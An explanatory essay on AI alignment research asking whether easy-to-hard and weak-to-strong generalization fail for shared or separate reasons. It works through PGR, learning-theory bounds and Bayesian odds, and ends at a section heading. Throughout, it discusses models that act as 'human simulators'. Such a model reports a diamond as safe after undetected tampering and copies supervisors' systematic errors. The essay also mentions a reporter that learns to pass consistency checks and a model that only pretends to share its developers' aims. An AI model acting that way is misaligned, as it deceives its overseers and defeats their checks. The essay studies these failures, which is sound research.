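# Whether easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization fail independently or together

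## The two kinds of generalization and what failing together would mean

Most AI systems that answer questions learn from labelled examples. Somebody marks answers as right or wrong, and training adjusts the model to give the answers marked right. This method needs markers who know the right answer, but developers want AI systems to do work that no person can reliably check. Researchers hope to get around this problem in two ways. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a model on easy questions with reliable labels and having it answer hard questions correctly. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Both have worked in some experiments and failed in others. Researchers have not settled whether the two fail for separate reasons or for the same one, which matters for any plan that relies on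 both.

### A case that needs both

Suppose a team wants a model to judge whether long mathematical proofs are correct. The team's mathematicians can check a proof of one or two pages, but not one of two hundred pages in any reasonable time, so the training examples have to be short proofs. Even with short proofs, the mathematicians sometimes accept a proof with a hidden gap or reject a valid step because it looks unfamiliar.

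The model must apply what it learns from short proofs to long ones, which is easy-to-hard generalization. It must also become more accurate than the mathematicians who marked the short proofs, which is weak-to-strong generalization. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model could judge a long proof exactly as the mathematicians would if they had the time, and so overlook the same gaps. It could also catch every error in the short proofs, including those the mathematicians missed, but fail to follow a long one.

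*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post that accompanied OpenAI's paper on the subject, describes a more general case. Developers want a large model to tell the truth on difficult questions whose answers they do not know, so they train it to generalize the concept "truth" from questions that humans can answer.

Under *covariate shift*, the questions change between training and use, but the rule that links a question to its right answer stays the same. Under *concept shift*, the training labels follow a somewhat different rule from the one the developer wants. Easy-to-hard generalization is a classic covariate shift problem, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the field's standard experiment. Weak-to-strong generalization has more to do with concept shift and noise in the labels.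 Below, *difficulty shift* means the gap in difficulty between the questions a model trains on and those it must answer, and *weak labels* means labels from a supervisor, human or model, that is less capable than the student and makes errors.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. If the mathematicians mislabel proofs at random, the student can't learn a pattern from their mistakes. But if they regularly pass flawed proofs by famous authors, the student can learn to do the same. An error that follows a learnable pattern is a *systematic error*. Burns and colleagues observe that one natural systematic error is to label easy examples well and hard examples badly, which makes the accuracy of weak labels depend on difficulty.

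A team can even reduce one problem by making the other worse. Ansh, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, mentions labelling only the examples the labeller is very confident about. The mathematicians would then mark only the simplest proofs. They would make fewer mistakes, but the model would have to generalize further to handle the two-hundred-page proof. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with models as supervisors, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The filter helped when the supervisor's labels were very bad, around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. Because the filter also shrank the training set, this result does not show how much the narrower choice of examples hurt performance.

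Easy-to-hard generalization also differs from transferring a skill between subjects. Ansh calls the first "difficulty generalization" and the second "domain generalization". To delay the need for difficulty generalization, Ansh suggests training AI systems under strong human supervision in a field that is hard but checkable, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and hoping that the skill transfers to AI safety research. Ansh still expects difficulty generalization to become necessary eventually.

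### How researchers measure each kind

Nobody can yet run the real experiment, in which humans supervise a model that surpasses them. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small model. For a given task they proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label a fresh set of examples. These are the weak labels, and the small model is the weak supervisor.
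2. They trained a large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the labels.

From the three accuracies they computed the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that weak supervision closes:

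PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 15 of the 20 points available, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on true ones. The student is no better than its supervisor at 0, and worse below 0.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used plain training on weak labels and typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The figure was roughly 10% for predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a more recent result on the same measure, meant as a benchmark for AI agents working on the problem. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and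 recovered 23% of the gap, using small open-weights Qwen models as supervisor and student.

PGR can overstate what a student gains from weak supervision, because its zero point is the supervisor's accuracy and a strong model may beat the supervisor without any training. Suppose the student in the example already scored 72% when it was simply given the questions. Training on weak labels then added three points, and most of the 0.75 reflects what the model could already do. In Burns and colleagues' chess puzzle experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without training.

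Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, chose the untrained model as the zero point for this reason. Their measure for easy-to-hard generalization, the supervision gap recovered, applies to accuracy on hard test questions:

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

All labels here are correct, and only the difficulty of the training questions varies. Hase and colleagues sorted questions mostly by human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and usually found an SGR between 70% and 100% in open models of up to 70 billion parameters. SGR fell as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74% when the prompt contained eighth-grade example questions and 57% when it contained third-grade ones.

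In a later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results. To measure difficulty, they collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six question sets and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assigns every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−β)). They then split each question set into ten bins from easiest to hardest, trained models on one bin and tested them on the others. Gains were greatest in neighbouring bins, shrank with distance, and at large distances sometimes became losses relative to the untrained model.

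The two studies mean different things by "hard", so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Kordi and colleagues found little correlation between human measures of difficulty and their own model-based measure, so a group of questions that is hard for models can include some that people find simple. Both kinds of difficulty matter for the mathematicians, because human difficulty determines which proofs they can label and model difficulty determines how far the model has to generalize. Neither study includes questions that people cannot answer, since scoring requires known answers. On present evidence, easy-to-hard generalization occurs over moderate gaps in difficulty but is doubtful over large ones.

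### Crossing labels with difficulty

To find out how the two losses combine, an experimenter has to impose both on the same model. The simplest design has four conditions. The student trains on true labels or on weak labels, and it trains on all questions or only on easy ones. The test always consists of hard questions with known answers. The accuracies here are invented:

| | Trains on all questions | Trains on easy questions only |
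|---|---|---|
| True labels | 90% | 84% |
| Weak labels | 80% | ? |

Leaving out the hard questions lowers the student's score by 6 points, and using weak labels lowers it by 10. If the losses add, the student that trains on weak labels for easy questions should lose 16 points and score 74%. A score of 60% would mean that the losses compound, because leaving out the hard questions lowers the score by 20 points instead of 6 when the labels are weak. A score of 79% would mean that they overlap, because leaving out the hard questions then lowers the score by only 1 point.

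Statisticians call the departure from simple addition the *interaction*. It equals the accuracy in the unknown cell minus 80, minus 84, plus 90, so it is 0 if that accuracy is 74%, −14 if it is 60% and +5 if it is 79%. How much the interaction matters depends on the supervisor's accuracy. If the supervisor scores 65% on the hard questions, the student in the unknown cell has a PGR of 0.36 when the losses add. When the losses compound and the student scores 60%, its PGR is −0.2, which means it does worse than its supervisor.

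The interpretation of such a table depends partly on the choice of scale. In odds, the three known accuracies are 9 to 1, 5.25 to 1 and 4 to 1. If each handicap multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the prediction for the last cell is 70%, not the 74% obtained by subtracting both drops in percentage points. An observed 72% would therefore count as compounding in percentage points but as overlap in odds. Only results well outside this range are worth interpreting.

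Weakness and difficulty are also entangled because a supervisor that errs mostly on hard questions produces cleaner labels when the experimenter removes those questions. The bottom right cell then differs from its neighbour in both the difficulty of the training questions and the error rate of the labels, and the improvement in the labels can be mistaken for overlap. Hase and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding random errors to the labels of college questions at twice the rate of high-school questions. Once the error rates reached 20% and 10%, the model trained on high-school questions did better on the college test than the one trained on college questions. An experimenter can equalize the error rates across cells, which isolates difficulty, or leave the supervisor as it is, which is closer to practice. In either case, the number of training examples should be equal across cells.

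### Why the interaction does not reveal the cause

It would be convenient if overlapping losses pointed to a shared cause and additive losses to separate ones. They do not.

If the two handicaps do harm through the same cause, their losses can either overlap or compound, depending on how strong each handicap is. Suppose that both push the student from judging whether a proof is correct towards predicting what the mathematicians would say about it. (A model that answers in this way is a *human simulator*.) If weak labels alone complete the change, leaving out the hard questions does little further damage, and the losses overlap. But the change may also have a threshold. For example, the correct concept might start with a lead of 10 units, of which weak labels remove 7 and easy-only training removes 6. Either handicap alone leaves the correct concept ahead, but together they remove 13, so the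 student switches and the losses compound.

Separate causes can also produce either overlap or compounding. The cleaner labels on easy questions were an example of overlap. In an example of compounding, weak labels might lead the student to misjudge one step in every hundred. About 95% of five-step proofs would then contain no misjudged step, but only 37% of hundred-step proofs would. A student that also trains on long proofs has a chance to detect and correct the fault, while one that trains only on short proofs has almost none. The losses would then compound even though the student never learned a wrong idea of correctness.

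An experimenter can test a suspected cause by changing it and seeing whether both failures change. To test the human simulator, they could make the mathematicians' verdicts easier or harder to predict, leave everything else alone, and measure the two single losses again. If the loss from weak labels falls from 10 points to 3 and the loss from easy-only training falls from 6 to 2, the suspected cause contributes to both. If the first falls and the second stays at 6, it contributes only to the loss from weak labels. The experimenter would also need to remeasure the condition with true labels on all questions, because the change may simply have made the model better at the task. Burns and colleagues took this precaution by giving the ceiling model the same extra training on unlabelled text from the task that they gave the students.

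Such an experiment is hard to run because the suspected cause is usually *salience*, which has no agreed measure in the literature. Salience is how readily a model falls back on a concept when the training data leave the choice open, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition of it among the open questions. Experimenters therefore have to change something they believe affects salience, and then argue that it did.

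### One model or many

"Failing together" has another meaning, which is easily confused with the one above. The four-condition table concerns losses *within one model*, and whether one handicap makes the other worse for a given student. A developer who has to choose methods for systems that do not exist yet also wants to know whether weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization tend to break down *in the same models*.

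Whether the two losses add within a model is a separate question from whether the two failures tend to occur in the same models. For example, one future model might lose nothing from weak labels or easy-only training, while another loses 10 points from weak labels, 6 from easy-only training, and 16 from both together. The losses add exactly within each model, yet both failures occur in the same model. The reverse is also possible. Losses could compound badly wherever both failures occur, even if models with one failure are no more likely to have the other. A single table therefore cannot show whether the failures are correlated across models. Showing that requires results from many different models, or knowledge of what causes the failures and which models that cause will affect.

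Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether safety techniques fail together across many models. They start from defence in depth, which means stacking several protections so that safety survives if some fail. Its value depends on how correlated the failures are. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, all ten fail once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They judge weak-to-strong generalization vulnerable to six of the seven conditions, most of which also threaten the standard methods of training on human or AI feedback.

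Dung and Mai stress that this argument is exploratory rather than a measurement, and easy-to-hard generalization is not among their seven techniques. But they list dangerous generalization from training as a condition that threatens six of them. Burns and colleagues had similarly remarked that alignment plans across the field that look different often depend on "heavily correlated assumptions". Their own plan assumes, among other things, that the concepts developers care about, such as honesty, will be natural to the future model. If that assumption is false, more than weak-to-strong generalization could fail.

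Three positions on the pair are worth separating:

- Difficulty shift and weak labels are separate risks, so their losses roughly add and a remedy for one leaves the other in place.
- Both hopes fail for one reason, namely that the model's most salient concept of a correct answer is something other than the truth, such as what a human would say.
- The two are distinct effects that rest on the same property of the training data; in the account of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), the property behind weak-to-strong gains is a supply of examples that contain both easy patterns, which the supervisor can use, and hard patterns, which only the student can learn.

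## The case that difficulty and weak labels are separate risks that add up

On this view, the mathematicians have two unrelated problems. Their training proofs are too short, and some of their labels are wrong. Each lowers the model's accuracy on long proofs, and solving one has no effect on the other.

The argument starts from the distinction between covariate shift, a change in which questions appear, and concept shift, a change in how questions are labelled. Let P(x) be the probability that question x appears in the training set, and P(y|x) the probability that it then has the label y. The probability of a labelled example is P(x) × P(y|x). Training only on short proofs changes P(x) and weak labels change P(y|x), so an experimenter can make either change without the other.

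Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, make much the same distinction. They call easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization related but slightly different problems, and consider the most important difference to be that a weak teacher "actually gets things wrong".

### An additive bound

A theorem from learning theory gives this position a mathematical form. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on the error of a classifier trained in one setting and used in another, such as a spam filter trained on some users' email and applied to a new user's. They do not assume that the right labels follow the same rule in both settings, but the bound is only useful if some single rule does well in both.

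Here the two settings are short proofs and long proofs, and a rule is any way of sorting proofs into correct and incorrect. Write S(a, b) for the share of short proofs on which rules a and b give different verdicts, and L(a, b) for the share of long proofs. Let h be the trained student, t the truth and w the mathematicians' labels. The bound needs two more quantities:

- λ is the error of the best single rule. Among all the rules the model could learn, let r be the one with the smallest total S(r, t) + L(r, t). That total is λ.
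- D is the distance between the two sets of proofs. Any two rules the model could learn disagree on some share of short proofs and some share of long ones. D is the largest gap between those two shares that any pair of rules produces.

The derivation uses one fact repeatedly. If two rules give different verdicts on a proof, any third rule must differ from at least one of them. The disagreement between a and b is therefore never larger than the disagreement between a and c plus that between c and b. This gives:

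1. L(h, t) ≤ L(h, r) + L(r, t)
2. L(h, r) ≤ S(h, r) + D, by the definition of D
3. S(h, r) ≤ S(h, t) + S(r, t)
4. S(h, t) ≤ S(h, w) + S(w, t)

The first three steps are the core of Ben-David and colleagues' proof. Their full theorem has a further term, because in practice one has to estimate D from a finite sample of unlabelled questions. The fourth step applies the same fact once more to bring in the weak labels. Substituting each line into the one above it gives

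L(h, t) ≤ S(h, w) + S(w, t) + D + λ

With some invented values, the bound looks like this:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S(h, w) | How often the student departs from its labels on short proofs | 0.03 |
| S(w, t) | How often those labels are wrong | 0.05 |
| D | Distance between short and long proofs | 0.12 |
| λ | Error of the best single rule for both | 0.04 |
| Sum | Highest possible error on long proofs | 0.24 |

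The student will misjudge at most 24% of the long proofs. Label errors contribute 5 percentage points to that bound, and distance contributes 12. If the other terms stay the same, hiring perfect labellers lowers the bound to 19%, while closing the distance instead lowers it to 12%. Either change leaves the other problem's contribution in place.

The two problems also have different remedies. For covariate shift, Ben-David and colleagues mention instance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the ones the model will face. For label errors, there are noise-robust training objectives, which limit the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. Instance weighting leaves wrong labels in place, and a model trained on corrected labels may still have seen only short proofs. Each remedy can also fail on its own problem. Instance weighting needs at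 least some training proofs that resemble long ones, and when Burns and colleagues tried a noise-robust objective on weak labels, it did no better than the standard one.

### Difficulty shift without label errors

If the risks are separate, each failure should sometimes occur without the other. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues removed all label errors and varied only difficulty.

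One of these experiments used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates puzzles and players on the same Elo scale by treating each attempt as a game between the two. The models had to predict the first move of the solution. Burns and colleagues trained them only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and used 50,000 puzzles for each cutoff except the lowest, which had 25,000. Every label was the best move. On test puzzles of all ratings together, the trained models beat the same models without this training. The benefit extended to puzzles harder than those in the training set, often to ratings of 1500 or more, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the trained models did about the same or slightly worse.

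Language tasks have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues derived difficulty from a series of models of increasing size, all trained on true labels. They defined an example's difficulty as the smallest model size at and above which every model answers it correctly. They then trained models on examples up to a given difficulty, keeping the training set size and test questions fixed. Accuracy generally rose with the cutoff, so leaving out harder examples lowered accuracy even when the labels were perfect. For small models, accuracy fell once the examples were too hard for them to fit. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well anyway.

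The result depends on the source of the difficulty ratings. When GPT-4 ranked the questions and the models were trained on the easiest 30% or 50%, generalization to harder questions looked considerably better. Burns and colleagues caution that noise in GPT-4's ratings may explain this, since a noisy ranking lets some hard questions into the easy set.

More recent evidence comes from Kordi and colleagues, who sorted questions into ten difficulty bins. Their six benchmarks have between 756 and 12,032 questions each and cover school science (ARC), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), expert-level multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH) and long stories such as murder mysteries (MuSR). They trained seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

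On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did rapidly worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale. On ARC, by contrast, training on any bin changed accuracy very little. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not. The larger models were more accurate overall but did not generalize noticeably better relative to their own starting point.

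The hardest bins do not seem to be hard because of wrong answer keys, which would have mixed up difficulty with label errors. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from these bins by hand and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of the bin. One correctly labelled third-grade question in the hardest ARC bin asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong.

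Models also generalized poorly in the other direction, and on BBH, those trained on the hardest questions became worse at the easy ones. This supports the view that a gap in difficulty between training and test questions does harm by itself. If models failed only because they answer as a human would, there would be no obvious reason for training on correctly labeled hard questions to hurt performance on easy ones. But the training sets were small (a tenth of ARC is 117 questions) and the models went through them five times, so some of the losses may come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples rather than from difficulty.

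These experiments support the claim that difficulty shift can cause a loss even when the labels are right, which is all the position requires. They don't show that training on easy questions usually fails. Hase and colleagues' results were much more favourable, and even the chess models improved on most puzzles.

### Weak labels without a difficulty shift

The clearest failure of weak supervision in the 2023 experiments was in reward modelling, which means predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies so that developers can use the predictions as a reward when they train the chatbot. The PGR was roughly 10%. Burns and colleagues took the comparisons that OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT and split them in half. A small model learned from the human preferences in one half and then labelled the other half for the student. This procedure did not make the student's training examples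 easier than its test examples.

The PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only moderately larger than its supervisor.

This result counts against one version of the shared-cause view. In reward modelling, the true labels are human preferences, so a student that predicted human verdicts perfectly would get a perfect score. The failure therefore can't come from the student predicting human opinion instead of the truth. A shared cause would have to involve predicting something else, such as what a smaller model would answer.

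Difficulty may still have played a part, since the small supervisor probably made more mistakes on subtle comparisons than on obvious ones. Burns and colleagues introduce their easy-to-hard experiments as a way to study this kind of label error. Holding the mix of questions fixed does not stop difficulty from affecting the labels.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound is an upper limit, so although its terms add, the actual losses may add, overlap or compound. In the worked example, the bound is 0.19 with true labels and 0.24 with weak ones. Suppose a student misjudges 6% of long proofs after training on true labels for short proofs, and 23% after training on weak labels for the same proofs. Each figure is within its bound, but the weak labels raise the student's error by 17 points while raising the bound by only 5. The chess and reward-modelling experiments can't show whether the losses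 add, because each imposes only one of the two handicaps.

The last term can also hide a shared cause. Both D and λ depend on which rules we count as ones the model "could learn", and no choice works well for a large model. If the set includes every rule the model can represent, it probably includes the true rule, so λ is close to 0. But it will also include pairs of rules that agree on every short proof and disagree on every long one, so D is 1 and the bound allows the student to be wrong every time.

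Getting a useful value such as 0.12 requires restricting the set to rules that training is likely to produce, and the truth may not be among them. Suppose that all the likely rules are variants of "what the mathematicians would say", and that the best of them misjudges 4% of short proofs and 20% of long ones. Then λ is 0.24. The student makes errors on long proofs because the truth is not in the set, and for the same reason it is likely to repeat the mathematicians' mistakes on short ones. The formula still has four separate terms, but one fact about the model explains both failures. The team could not detect this by measuring λ, because that requires the right verdicts on long proofs. Ben-David and colleagues say that if no rule does well in both settings, training in the first offers no hope of finding a good rule for the second.

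A more basic problem is that the bound can't account for the success of weak-to-strong generalization. Suppose the mathematicians mislabel 5% of short proofs. A student that copies every label has a disagreement of 0, so the first two terms sum to 0.05, which is also its true error on short proofs. A student that corrects every mistake makes no errors on short proofs, but it gets a worse bound, because its disagreement is 0.05 and the same terms sum to 0.10. Since the sum always includes the labels' own error rate, the bound can never show that a student will beat its supervisor on the same questions.

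Students do beat their supervisors, sometimes by a wide margin. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labelled 56.6% of the images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, the student reached 64.2%. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the questions did not shift. The bound was at least AlexNet's error rate of 43.4%, but the student's error rate was 35.8%.

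Wu and Sahai prove a more extreme case for a simple mathematical model with linear classifiers. As the amount of data grows, the teacher's labels become almost as bad as random guesses, and the student can reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes. Yet the student's error approaches 0 if it has enough weakly labelled examples, while with too few it also does no better than guessing. For the successful student, the first two terms of the bound would add up to about 1, because the labels are wrong about half the time and the student disagrees with them about as often.

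The student in this proof can succeed because the correct pattern stands out more in its features than in the teacher's. How much a pattern stands out helps determine whether weak labels do lasting harm, but the additive bound has no term for it. This property is also close to what researchers mean by salience, the suspected shared cause.

Some experimental evidence supports a role for salience. To make the reward-modelling task more salient, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing which replies people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Part of the loss from weak labels therefore seems to depend on how the student represents the task, not only on how many labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues did not test whether similar training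 would also reduce the loss from training only on easy examples.

Salience could also explain the chess result. Before any puzzle training, the models were trained on games by players rated 1800 or higher, which show the moves those players made rather than the best moves. Players of that strength usually find the best move in puzzles rated below 1300, so training on those puzzles does little to teach a model to predict the best move rather than the move a good player would make. The two differ more often in puzzles rated above 2000, where a model that had learned to predict the good player's move would do poorly. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their data do not rule it out.

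The fact that each failure can occur alone is therefore weaker evidence for separate causes than it first appears. Suppose a model tends to judge proofs as a human expert would. If it trains on short proofs with true labels, this tendency may do no visible harm until the model meets long proofs, where experts make more mistakes. If it trains on weak labels for proofs of every length, training rewards the model for repeating the experts' mistakes. An experimenter who tested difficulty and weak labels separately would see two distinct failures, even though the same tendency caused both.

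## The case that both fail when the model's concept of a correct answer is what a human would say

According to the shared-cause position, both failures come from a model's tendency to answer as a human would. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked out the argument in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. They focused mainly on easy questions that people label correctly, but the same reasoning extends to weak labels.

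### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system chooses sequences whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts look good only because somebody will tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast the video correctly in these cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

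Training the reporter requires answers that the developers trust. They could let a weaker AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and train the reporter only on those cases. They would hope that the reporter also answers correctly when the tampering is too subtle for anyone to see. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since putting the predictor's understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

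However, two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the room.
- The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

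When people can follow everything, their beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. They differ when a thief tampers with the camera in a way no viewer would notice. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. Adding easy examples would not help, because the two reporters agree on all of them.

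This argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it probably will. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case and reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation where it fails.

### How much each label counts

Bayes' rule makes it possible to compare the effects of easy questions and weak labels. Suppose the student can adopt one of two concepts of a correct proof, "true" (T) or "what the mathematicians would say" (H). It expects 10% of labels to contradict whichever concept is the right one. Training then updates the odds between them:

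P(H | labels) / P(T | labels) = P(H) / P(T) × the product, over all labels, of P(label | H) / P(label | T)

The first ratio on the right is the student's preference before it sees any labels. Each label multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio.

Now suppose the mathematicians label 1,000 proofs and make a systematic error on 20 of them, marking flawed proofs by famous authors as correct.

- Both concepts predict a correct label on a proof that the mathematicians judge correctly. The ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1.
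- Only H predicts a systematic error. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.
- Neither concept predicts a random error, such as a slip of the pen. The ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1.

The 980 correct labels leave the odds unchanged, while the 20 systematic errors multiply them by 9^20, or about 10^19. Only a correct label on a proof that the mathematicians would misjudge shifts the odds towards the truth, multiplying them by 1/9, and the mathematicians can't supply such labels themselves.

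The table shows the outcomes for two students, one starting with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the truth and the other with the same odds in favour of the mathematicians' verdict.

| Training set | Effect of the labels | Student that starts at 100 to 1 for truth | Student that starts at 100 to 1 for human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on all 1,000 proofs | 9^20 for truth | Truth | Truth |
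| Only the 980 proofs that the mathematicians judge correctly | None | Truth, 100 to 1 | Human verdict, 100 to 1 |
| The same 980 proofs and three systematic errors | 729 for human verdict | Human verdict, about 7 to 1 | Human verdict, 72,900 to 1 |
| The mathematicians' labels on all 1,000 proofs | 9^20 for human verdict | Human verdict | Human verdict |

The student's initial preference decides the outcome only when the labels are easy and clean. A student that initially favours the human verdict will keep that preference and fail on proofs that the mathematicians would misjudge. If it trains on weak labels instead, it will repeat the labels' systematic errors, so the initial preference can cause both failures. But systematic errors also push the student towards the human verdict, and enough of them will change the preference of a student that initially favoured the truth. In this model,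 a student that fails after clean, easy training will therefore also copy systematic errors, but the reverse doesn't follow, because the errors themselves may have changed its preference.

Clean easy questions give some protection to the student that favours the truth, but a few errors can undo it. With two systematic errors among the easy proofs, the truth stays ahead by 100 to 81, but with three it loses. Even a student that starts at a million to one for the truth switches after seven errors, which is less than 1% of the labels. Because the number of errors matters rather than their share, a larger training set needs a proportionally lower error rate. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that if the reporter needs 10,000 examples, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

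Christiano and colleagues consider label errors easier to deal with than a bad initial preference. Developers could penalize only answers that a person is confident are wrong, or train an AI critic to point out possible mistakes so that the labeller can abstain. They could also recheck the few examples that most influence what the reporter learns. These measures reduce systematic errors, but none changes the preference that decides the outcome when no errors remain. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that others see label errors as the core obstacle. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that for a sufficiently powerful AI system the best predictor of the labels will always involve the person who gave them.

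A student that predicts human verdicts can still outperform its supervisor, because it does not reproduce the supervisor's random errors. If the mathematicians make 20 systematic errors and 50 random ones, a perfect simulator of their judgment makes only the 20 systematic errors. Recovering part of the performance gap therefore doesn't prove that the student has learned the truth.

### What the calculation assumes

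The largest simplification is that the student has only two concepts to choose from. A third possibility, "correct, except that proofs by famous authors always pass", predicts all 20 errors as well as the human verdict does. A student that adopted it would repeat this one mistake and judge every other long proof correctly. If the student initially considers this concept 100 times less likely than plain truth, the labels can favour the human verdict over both alternatives together by a factor of at most about 100, instead of 10^19. Systematic errors are therefore much more dangerous when they are varied, because a short list of exceptions can't explain them.

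Multiplying by 9 for every error also assumes that the errors are independent once the concept is fixed. If one mathematician misread the instructions and mislabelled 20 proofs, a student that accounts for mistakes coming in batches would treat them more like one piece of evidence than 20.

The size of this effect also depends on the assumed noise rate. At 30% instead of 10%, each systematic error multiplies the odds by 7/3, and 20 errors multiply them by about 23 million. At 45%, 20 errors multiply them by only about 55. A student that expects unreliable labels is therefore harder to mislead. But if it estimates the noise rate from the data and gets 2%, each systematic error multiplies the odds by 49.

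Neural networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule, so the initial preference stands for everything that makes training settle on one concept when several fit the labels equally well, including the network's architecture and its earlier training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove related results without assuming a noise rate or an initial preference. They consider an AI system that gives the answer with the highest expected reward in every situation within a given range. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, given what the system observes, the most likely verdict sometimes differs from the most likely truth. Two of their theorems parallel the cases above:

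- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such system simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest system or a simulator, provided the training method is indifferent between systems that earn the full reward.

According to the theorems, then, simulation is certain when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes and only possible when it doesn't. But the proof that it is certain covers only situations from the training range. A system that had learned the truth with an exception for famous authors would also earn the full reward there, so the proof does not establish that the system would follow the evaluator everywhere else. The theorem about perfect feedback assumes that training favours no solution over another that earns the same reward, whereas real training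 methods do favour some. It shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often such training produces an honest system. Friedl and colleagues also note that if the evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable noise, honesty may still earn the most reward.

### Why today's students may be poor imitators

The calculation seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which students often outperformed supervisors that made many mistakes. If each mistake had counted 9 to 1 in favour of imitation, the students should have copied their supervisors and recovered almost none of the performance gap.

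Perhaps the students had no existing concept that predicted those mistakes. A supervisor's errors favour imitation only if the student can predict them. Burns and colleagues call this *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers train them on human text. The students in these experiments had no special training in imitating small models, and the larger students may have found this harder. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may look better than those of future models with human supervisors. In a separate experiment, they made the supervisor's errors trivial to imitate.

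In the proof example, a language model has read many reviews, textbooks and forum discussions in which mathematicians evaluate arguments. It could learn from these that reviewers trust famous authors. It has probably read much less about which proofs a model a hundredth of its size would misjudge. So each mistake by the human supervisor may do more harm than one by the small model, even if the human is more accurate.

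Burns and colleagues point out another difference, which they call *pretraining leakage*. Many of their test tasks, such as simple science questions, probably appeared in some form in the students' pretraining text. People often write the correct answers to these questions, so what people say and what is true are largely the same. Knowledge beyond what humans have would not appear in human text in the same way, and may be harder to draw out. A good result on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of whether the student would give the true answer or the human one on questions that people get wrong.

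Both points are predictions about future models, and Burns and colleagues did not measure how salient human judgement was in the models they used. They list three properties that might help developers recognize the right concept without true labels. The concept should be able to give answers that differ from the supervisor's when the supervisor is wrong, be natural to the model, and give consistent answers. A human simulator could have all three to some degree. Its answers would differ from labels that result from random slips, and a concept of human judgement may be very natural to a model trained on human text. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, although they call their argument for this far from watertight.

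### Whether truth is the more natural concept

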